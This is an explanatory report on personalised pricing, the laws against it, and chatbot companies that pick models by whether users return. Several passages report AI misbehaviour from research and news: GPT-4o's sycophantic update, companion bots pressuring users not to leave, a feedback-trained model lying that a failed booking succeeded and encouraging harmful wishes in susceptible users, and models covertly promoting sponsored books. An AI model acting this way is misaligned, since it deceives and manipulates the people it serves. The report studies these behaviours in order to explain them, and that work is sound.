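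In simulations, a ban like the British one improved customers' welfare by an amount equivalent to a 1.1% rise in consumption. People without self-control problems lost a little because they had less credit for emergencies. Requiring consent worked about as well if customers understood their own weaknesses. If they did not, they tended to accept increases that harmed them, whereas the ban still helped.

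Lenders can apply the British rule without a harm model because they already have the figures it needs. A customer is in persistent debt if they pay more in interest and fees than they repay of the debt itself. But some long-term borrowers fall outside this definition. If a customer who owes $4,000 pays $800 in interest and $900 off the debt in a year, and spends another $900 on the card, the balance is still $4,000 at the end of the year and the lender may raise the limit.

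## Online shops: forecasting what a customer will pay

Insurers and lenders can justify some price differences by differences in risk. An online shop has less justification, because a box of crackers costs the shop the same whoever buys it. Many shops use software that can forecast what a customer will pay, but there is little public evidence of how often they use it to set prices for individual customers.

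### Estimating what a shopper will pay

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, published its staff's early findings on this software in January 2025. Some tools forecast how likely a group of shoppers is to buy from a shop within the next month. Their inputs can include past orders, a rough location based on the shopper's internet address, and actions on the website, such as how far the shopper scrolls or how much of a video they watch. In the staff's hypothetical examples, a shop might infer that a shopper who sorts products by lowest price is short of money, and that one who pays for fast delivery of infant formula is a parent in too much of a hurry to care about the price.

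To choose a price, the shop also needs to know how the likelihood of a purchase changes with the price. A standard model is

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × price)),

where a measures how much the shopper wants the item and b measures how strongly a higher price puts them off. The shop estimates both numbers from the shopper's data and then picks the price that maximises (price − cost) × P(buy).

In an invented example, a pair of headphones costs the shop $30. One shopper has a = 3 and b = 0.05, and another has a = 5.5 and b = 0.10. Both have a 62% chance of buying at $50, but the most profitable price is about $65 for the first shopper and $53 for the second.

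The best way to estimate b is to vary the price at random, because past records are a poor guide to it, as they are with DraftKings' bonuses and lenders' interest rates.

### Prices, discounts and rankings

The most direct way to use the forecast is to show each shopper a different price. A shop can get the same result less noticeably by setting the price at $50 for everyone and sending a $10 coupon only to people who would not pay $50.

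The FTC's staff describe a hypothetical pharmacy that sends discount codes to infrequent buyers who may stop shopping there, but not to regular customers, because they are likely to buy anyway. This is targeting by uplift, and the regular customers pay more for the same reason that loyal customers of British insurers did.

A shop can also change which products a customer sees first. In another of the staff's examples, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The parent is likely to spend more, but someone checking for unequal prices would find none, because each thermometer costs the same for everybody.

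### Other reasons for prices to differ

People often confuse personal prices with two other practices. In dynamic pricing, a shop changes its prices with demand, stock or competitors' prices. In a random price test, a shop assigns shoppers different prices at random to see how sales respond.

| Practice | What sets the price | What two people see for the same item at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
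| Dynamic pricing | Demand, stock, competitors | The same price |
| Random price test | Chance | Sometimes different prices, whoever they are |
| Personal pricing | Data about the shopper | Different prices if their data differ |

These distinctions are harder to draw when prices vary by location. An office supplies chain might charge less at a shop that has a competitor nearby and show online visitors the prices at their nearest branch. Those prices depend on the local market, but the website has to know where the visitor is. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a more suspicious case. A reporter for a San Francisco news outlet changed a browser's location and found that travel sites charged people in Phoenix less than people in San Francisco for the same hotel rooms in New York. Local supply cannot explain that difference, because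 the rooms were the same.

Random price tests can also lead to personal prices. A shop needs only the average results to learn whether $3.99 or $4.89 brings in more money. If it also records who bought at each price, it has the data to estimate b for different kinds of shopper.

### What the FTC found

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to hand over information about their pricing products. The staff's findings draw on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, and the retail software suppliers Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. These companies sell software and advice to shops, and together they had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, online casinos and sports betting firms.

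The staff found tools that recommend prices, tools that sort customers into groups, and tools that rank products. Some pricing tools work only at the level of a store or group of stores, using total sales and competitors' prices. Others can collect data on one person's browsing and purchases and decide whether to offer that person a discount. Several companies selling these tools told clients to expect revenue to grow by 2 to 5%, or margins to increase by 1 to 4%. These are the sellers' own claims, and higher margins can come from lower costs as well as higher prices.

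The documents show what the tools can do and what data they can use. The staff's most striking examples, including the pharmacy and the thermometers, are hypothetical. Some of the companies denied that their tools were designed or used to set individual prices, and the staff drew no conclusion about the tools' effect on prices.

The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish the findings. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson complained that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out findings from "a couple months" of documents. Ferguson later became chairman, and according to TechSpot's *FTC warns companies over AI-powered personalized pricing*, the agency had still not released a full report when it returned to the subject in August 2026. In October it ordered nine more companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use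 personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers could be more informative because these companies sell directly to consumers.

### The Instacart test

In December 2025 three American organisations, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and its partners Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, published *Same Cart, Different Price*. It describes live tests with 437 shoppers in four cities on Instacart, an app for ordering groceries from local shops. The shoppers added the same items from the same store to their baskets at the same time, so changes in demand could not explain any difference in price.

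Tom's Guide's *Massive report discovers Instacart charges different prices at the same stores* says that nearly three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and one had as many as five. At a Seattle store, some shoppers saw a box of crackers at $3.99 and others saw it at $4.89, 23% more.

Instacart replied that these were "limited, short-term, and randomized" tests to help shops set their prices, that the tests did not use personal data, and that most customers saw the standard price. The three-quarters figure alone does not disprove this last claim, which Tom's Guide considers false. If 40 people look at an item and each has a 95% chance of seeing the standard price, there is still an 87% chance that at least one sees a different price. Knowing how many people saw each price would be more informative.

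The organisations' press release, *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025), warned that the experiments could cost a family more than $1,000 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the high prices. If Instacart assigned prices at random for each item in each order, most families would pay more than average for some items and less for others, so their annual bills would be close to the average.

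On 22 December, 13 days after the report came out, Instacart said it was ending the program. The report showed convincingly that Instacart charged people different prices for the same groceries without their knowledge, but not that the price depended on who the shopper was. To show that, the researchers would have needed to find that something about the shoppers, such as their past orders or neighbourhood, predicted who got the higher prices.

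Neither the FTC's findings nor the Instacart test shows an online shop charging an individual more because of a forecast about them. Companies may well do this, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. The New York City Council has cited a claim by a whistleblower at a large ride-hailing company that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. If true, this would be a nasty form of personal pricing, but the claim rests on one person's account.

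### Who gains from personal prices

Personal prices can help some buyers and hurt others, even when the forecasts are perfect. In an invented example, a jacket costs the shop $20, and a poorer buyer would pay up to $40 for it. The table compares two cases, one where a richer buyer would pay up to $100 and one where the richer buyer would pay only up to $50. The shop prices the jacket a dollar below a buyer's limit, and a buyer's gain is their limit minus the price.

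| Richer buyer's limit | Pricing | Richer buyer pays | Poorer buyer pays | Shop's profit | Richer buyer's gain | Poorer buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | One price | $99 | Doesn't buy | $79 | $1 | $0 |
| $100 | Personal prices | $99 | $39 | $98 | $1 | $1 |
| $50 | One price | $39 | $39 | $38 | $11 | $1 |
| $50 | Personal prices | $49 | $39 | $48 | $1 | $1 |

If the richer buyer would pay $100, a shop with one price earns most by charging $99, which is too much for the poorer buyer. Personal prices let it sell to the poorer buyer too, and nobody is worse off. If the richer buyer would pay only $50, a shop with one price would charge $39 and sell to both. Personal prices then add no sales and move $10 from the richer buyer to the shop. In both cases, personal prices give the shop almost all the gain from trade.

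Real shops have less power than this. If a shop overestimates the second buyer's limit and charges $59, it loses the sale. If another shop sells the jacket for $42, the richer buyer has no reason to pay $49 if they compare prices. The shop therefore wants to know whether a customer will do so, which may have little to do with income.

Personal pricing is most likely to lower prices for poorer buyers when the forecast mainly reflects what people can afford. The argument that it helps the poor is weaker when the forecast mainly reflects urgency or inattention, because the discounts can then easily go to people who need them less. A shopper with plenty of free time may hunt for bargains, while someone who works two jobs buys from the first website they find. A person stranded with a dying phone battery is willing to pay more because of their situation, and they may also be poor.

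### New York: from a notice to a ban

New York had the first general law on the subject to take effect. Since 10 November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price has had to display this notice beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, but the attorney general must first send a warning and give the company time to comply. The law exempts insurers and many financial firms.

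The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law in a federal court in New York under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate statements that businesses must print. The law survived the challenge, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

On 4 June 2026 the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the notice with a ban. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November, according to Smalley. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) gives her deadline as 31 December. If she signs it that day, it will take effect in late June 2027.

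The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines "surveillance pricing" as using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services. It would also ban collecting personal data for this purpose. The penalty would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Only the attorney general could enforce the ban, because legislators removed a clause that would have let customers sue.

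The bill has several exemptions:

- It does not apply to insurers.
- Lenders may still use personal data to judge creditworthiness and set the price of credit accordingly.
- Shops may offer discounts to members of loyalty schemes, and to groups such as veterans or pensioners who identify themselves.
- Shops may base discounts on what a customer has bought from them before, if they disclose this and do not combine it with other data.

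A shop must offer each personal discount to everyone who meets its published conditions. The pharmacy in the FTC's example could still offer 20% off to customers who have not ordered for three months. But it would have to publish the rule, and some regular customers might then wait three months to get the discount. A secret uplift score built from browsing and location data would be much harder to use legally.

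The Business Council of New York State attacked an earlier version of the bill in *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026). It agreed that companies should not use personal data to charge people more than the standard price, but objected that the ban would also stop them from charging less. The objection is fair for customers like the poorer buyer in the example, whom the shop serves only because it can charge them less. But a shop chooses its own standard price. It could raise the jacket's standard price to $49 and give the poorer buyer $10 off, which has the same effect as charging the richer buyer $10 more.

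The bill regulates prices, so a shop could apparently still use a customer's data to list expensive thermometers first. It probably would not have stopped Instacart's tests either, if Instacart did assign prices at random. A shop running such a test may still use an account number to keep showing each customer the same price, and it is unclear whether that would count as using personal data.

### California and other places

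California's AB 2564 would have banned retailers from using personal data to set prices. The California State Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026), an analysis of the April version, lists two exceptions: differences in the cost of serving customers, and discounts available to everyone who meets published conditions. The state Senate passed an amended version by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August 2026, the last day of the session, but the Assembly did not hold the required final vote by midnight. Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies* blames industry opposition and "small business fear mongering". The California Retailers Association said it hoped to start next year with the areas of agreement, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*.

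Maryland and Connecticut passed bans before New York's legislature did. Their laws cover food retailers and delivery services. New Jersey's governor signed a ban on 23 July 2026, and Seattle followed in October. On 12 November the New York City Council voted 44–5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who worked on the city's bill, said that companies that have to change their pricing for New York may change it nationwide.

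### Does a notice change what shoppers do?

New York's current notice probably does little for an individual shopper. Someone who sees it beside a $49 jacket learns that the shop used their data to set the price, but not which data, or whether other people are paying $39 or $59. They may turn down a good offer because the notice alarms them. Checking another shop would be sensible, but the customers who pay most under personal pricing are often those who don't compare prices. A shop could measure the notice's effect by showing it to a random half of its customers in a state that doesn't require it, though it would have little reason to publish the result.

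In August 2026, the FTC released a draft policy under which it could treat undisclosed personal pricing as deceptive when customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that Congress has not let it ban the practice "in all circumstances". Companies would have to disclose the basis for the personal price and the type of data behind it, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Framework for Personalized Pricing* (2026). Shoppers would have good reason to compare prices if they learned that their own price was based on a prediction that they were unlikely to do so.

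A notice may have more effect on the shop, which might give up personal pricing to avoid displaying an embarrassing notice next to every price. Instacart's quick retreat suggests that bad publicity can work. But a notice embarrasses a shop only while it is unusual, and customers may stop noticing it once most shops display one. Showing the standard price next to the personal one would be more useful, because customers could see at once whether they were paying more.

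## Chatbots: choosing models by whether users return

A chatbot company can use a forecast to change how its product talks to people, much as an online shop can use one to change a price or the order of its products. The chatbot company tries several versions of a model on samples of users, then gives everybody the version that brings the most users back. OpenAI, which develops and runs ChatGPT, relied on such a test in April 2025, but withdrew the winning version within days because users found it excessively flattering.

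### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

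The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. In an invented example, someone asks about a bad business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w, the totals are

frank answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

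and the flattering answer wins once w exceeds about 0.29. OpenAI has not published its weights, but it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sycophancy means excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Ratings can easily reward it, since people often rate advice before they find out whether it was any good.

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred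 HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Staff also tried HH themselves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

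### Where OpenAI and the Times differ

The two accounts match on the main points. OpenAI admits it launched the update because users had responded well, despite some testers' unease, and says this was "the wrong call". According to both, training that relied too heavily on what users liked was at fault, although OpenAI thinks other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory, may have contributed.

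OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the formal test reports mentioned only tone while staff discussed sycophancy elsewhere. But the decision to release the model looks worse in the Times's version, because OpenAI's own staff would already have identified the fault.

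OpenAI is also vaguer about the A/B test. It says such tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and that people who tried the update liked it. It doesn't mention that they came back more often, the result with the clearest commercial value.

Finally, the accounts differ on the version that OpenAI restored, which OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in March and known as GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that HH was not the only recent update to make ChatGPT "too sycophant-y". OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

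The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain problems that lasted through the spring and summer.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This will help only if satisfaction is measured over a long enough period. HH had already done well on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up.

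Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

### A retention test as a forecast of churn

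The spokesperson has a point, because people do abandon tools that don't work. But a retention test cannot distinguish a useful chatbot from one that users find hard to leave.

Whereas a churn model scores individual users, a retention test estimates how many will leave under each version of the product. The usual measure is day-X retention, which *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a paper on the companion app Chai, defines as the share of users who use the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. For a version v,

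R(v) = test users of v who return on day X / all test users of v.

If the firm assigns versions at random, R(v) forecasts what retention would be with every user on v, and 1 − R(v) forecasts churn. The firm then releases the version with the highest R(v). DraftKings reportedly used its churn forecast to help decide who got a bonus, whereas here the firm uses the forecast to choose the product all users get. The difference in retention between two versions also indicates the firm's performative power, which is how much it can change users' average behaviour by changing its algorithm.

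The firm can choose a model by whether users return without knowing why they return. For example, a new version might be slightly better for most users but make a small group dependent on it.

| Users | Share of users | Return with old version | Return with new version | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98% | 50% | 51% | 0.98 points |
| Users prone to dependence | 2% | 50% | 75% | 0.50 points |
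| All users | 100% | 50% | 51.48% | 1.48 points |

A third of the gain comes from 2% of the users. The firm sees only the bottom row unless it looks for the vulnerable group, which requires some kind of harm model. In early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to the Times. When it later analysed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%.

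Slow harms are also easy to miss because long tests are hard to run. To measure day-30 retention, a company has to keep the same users on the same version for at least 30 days. Next-day retention is much quicker to measure, but a user who returns counts as a success on both measures, even if they regret the habit six months later.

### Eight rounds of tests on a mental-health chatbot

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, has automated much of this process. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe its system in *SAGE*. AI agents analyse users' conversations, identify which behaviour is associated with users returning, and write up to three new system prompts. Clinicians review the prompts, and the company tests them on users for about 48 hours. The prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention then replaces the current one, provided it has not done worse on tests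 of safety and sycophancy.

Over eight rounds, the measured gains compounded to a 29.4% relative increase in next-day retention. That figure is too high because of the winner's curse. A company that always picks the version with the best result tends to pick versions whose results were partly luck. After a statistical correction, Zhu and colleagues put the gain at 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds gave a convincing result on their own. The company has no holdout group on the original prompt, because its policy forbids keeping users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse.

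The safety and sycophancy tests are an improvement on OpenAI's process in April 2025, because a prompt that fails them cannot be chosen, however popular it is. But the tests can stop only the problems they detect, and the choice among the prompts that pass still depends on retention.

Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a stand-in for health partly because Ash users who engage more also tend to improve more on depression scores. But the Times reports that in a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long trial of 981 people. Neither pattern shows that use caused the outcomes. People who feel better may be more willing to keep using Ash, and lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Retention is an especially awkward target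 for a mental-health service because it falls when users recover and no longer need the service.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Some chatbots try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that offer artificial friends or partners. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. The researchers classified the chatbots' replies by hand.

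PolyBuzz answered with emotional pressure in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. It gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies (the neutral one was worded slightly differently) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

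| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
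| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, and the pushier replies did so partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to the pressure. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. In a third experiment, the "one more thing" hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

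A company that chose replies by conversation length would pick the curiosity hook. A company that used a long retention test might reject the clingy and aggressive replies, since people said these would make them more likely to quit. But it might well keep the hook, which did not significantly increase people's intention to quit. These intentions, stated after reading one exchange, are only a rough guide to what people would do after a month.

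The audit doesn't show why the apps reply this way. A company may have asked for clinginess or selected for it, but a language model can also pick up such lines from fiction, and on some of these apps users write the characters themselves. Chai's result makes it harder to blame retention targets. The 2023 paper names day-30 retention as the usual target on Chai's platform, yet Chai had the lowest rate of emotional pressure among the five apps that used any.

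### Training on ratings from susceptible users

An A/B test picks one version for everybody, but training on users' ratings can produce a model that treats some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards replies with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

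In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking software failed. Users gave bad ratings when told about the error, and they could not see whether the booking had gone through. The trained model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. The researchers made 98% of the simulated users reward sensible advice and the other 2% reward encouragement of harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, so a model could earn top ratings from both groups only by treating them differently. After training, the model encouraged the harmful wishes of the 2% and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. It distinguished the two groups using the background information it received about each user, even when that information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

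This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model filter out bad conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model trained on the filtered conversations stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip.

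These users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance that some would reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that such training can produce targeting, but not how often this happens with real people. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

A milder problem has since occurred with real users, whose ratings helped to make an updated version of GPT-4o flattering. Other research suggests that sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. People also trusted sycophantic models more, which could make them more likely to return.

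*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised error rates by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the question included the user's own belief. A company that selects the version of its chatbot people find most pleasant could therefore make it less accurate without meaning to.

### The sponsored book experiments

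A chatbot company can also profit from what users buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers to test how well chatbots sell. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing by chance would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

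The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
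| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did not sell significantly more sponsored books than the search engine. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a very large effect. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the researchers left the choice of tactics to the models.

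Two important results did not reach statistical significance. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of one. The labels may help somewhat, though more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others because the two groups took part in separate experiments, a few weeks apart.

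The study also tested whether people valued what they had chosen. Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. Another explanation is that most people in every group cared so little about their book that they preferred a dollar, and such people may be unusually easy to steer. After the researchers explained the experiment, about another 5% of participants in each persuasion group gave up their book. Someone choosing a mortgage or a medicine would probably be harder to steer, though a bad choice would also do them far more harm.

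Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on twelve models and found that a short instruction from the user, about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them. The instruction did not solve the problem when the sponsored product was harmful. It also helps only users who suspect a bias, and few participants in the book experiments did.

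### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheap "Go" plan. The first ads were sponsored links below the chat. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and ad interactions. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and cannot see anyone's chats.

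ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about a dollar a year for each weekly user, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. OpenAI points out that ads pay for a free version that many people could not otherwise have.

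OpenAI has promised that ads will not affect ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply and a separate one finds candidate ads. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries to look for matching ads, and also uses a language model that reads the chat and nominates candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that an auction then helps decide which ad appears.

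If OpenAI keeps to this design, ChatGPT resembles the neutral chatbot in the book experiments much more than the persuasive one, which is a substantial protection for users. But OpenAI still benefits when people use ChatGPT more, because each additional conversation is another chance to show an ad. A model that OpenAI chooses because it brings users back daily can increase advertising revenue even if it never mentions a product.

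The boundary may also move, since Battelle notes that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and ways for businesses to interact with users. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that users can talk to after clicking a business's ad. Users should know that such an agent works for an advertiser, but that knowledge may not protect them, since the participants who saw warnings and labels in the book experiment had it too.

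A sponsor can also influence a recommendation without changing the part of the system that makes it. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, had one model ask a simulated shopper a question about two products, and a second model recommend one of them without knowing which was sponsored. When the question was neutral, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Telling the first model only that the platform would profit from one product, while asking it to remain helpful, had no effect. The test had only 40 cases and no human shoppers, but it shows why keeping advertisers out of the final answer may not stop them from influencing it.

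### What a business may have the model do to its users

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell other businesses access to their models, which those businesses use to build their own chatbots. The business is then the operator, and the developer's rules limit how the business may treat its users.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business deploying the chatbot, then the user's. The business can set the chatbot's tone and restrict what it talks about. In an example from the first version, published in May 2024, a magazine tells its chatbot not to help customers unsubscribe and to offer them discounts instead. The chatbot may offer a discount, but if the customer refuses, it should explain that it cannot cancel the subscription and say where to get help.

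Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets similar limits. A business may give Claude a persona, limit it to certain tasks or have it avoid certain subjects, but may not turn it against users. Whatever the business wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise their engagement or reliance, and a companion chatbot that begged a user not to leave would plainly break these rules.

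Both documents allow ordinary selling, and it is hard to tell exactly where selling becomes manipulation. They also govern what the model does in a conversation more than how a business chooses between versions of its chatbot. A business could write 20 system prompts that all obey the rules, test them on its users, and keep the one that brings back the most users.

The evidence of compliance is mixed. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company released HH without a test that could have detected it. In the book experiments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the five models that followed instructions to promote random books and hide the promotion. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models in any condition. Outright false claims were rare. Claude Opus 4.5 came out before Anthropic's new constitution, so the result is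 weak evidence about models trained on that constitution since. A business might also argue that steering someone towards one decent novel instead of another does not harm them, though hiding the sponsorship would be harder to defend.

AI companies can also cut off a business that uses their models. Replika, for example, once ran on OpenAI's technology. In 2020, some of OpenAI's staff worried that Replika's users were becoming dependent on their companions, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually parted ways, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations with adults in ChatGPT.

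## When a forecast becomes steering

A company uses a retention test to choose one version of a chatbot for all its users. An online game company can choose separately for each player, because it decides who plays whom and so has considerable control over who wins. In 2017, researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), a large American games publisher, proposed using that control to reduce churn.

### Engagement Optimized Matchmaking

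Most competitive online games pair players of similar skill, because designers assume that people enjoy a close match. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned that assumption and proposed a system called Engagement Optimized Matchmaking. They grouped players of a popular EA game by the results of their last three matches and counted how many in each group then stopped playing for at least seven days.

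| Last three results, in order | Share who then stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win (also draw, loss, win; loss, draw, win; and three draws) | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss (also draw, loss, loss; and loss, draw, loss) | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

The latest match seems to matter most. Players who had just ended a losing streak were about half as likely to stop as those who had lost again, and less likely to stop than those who had won all three matches.

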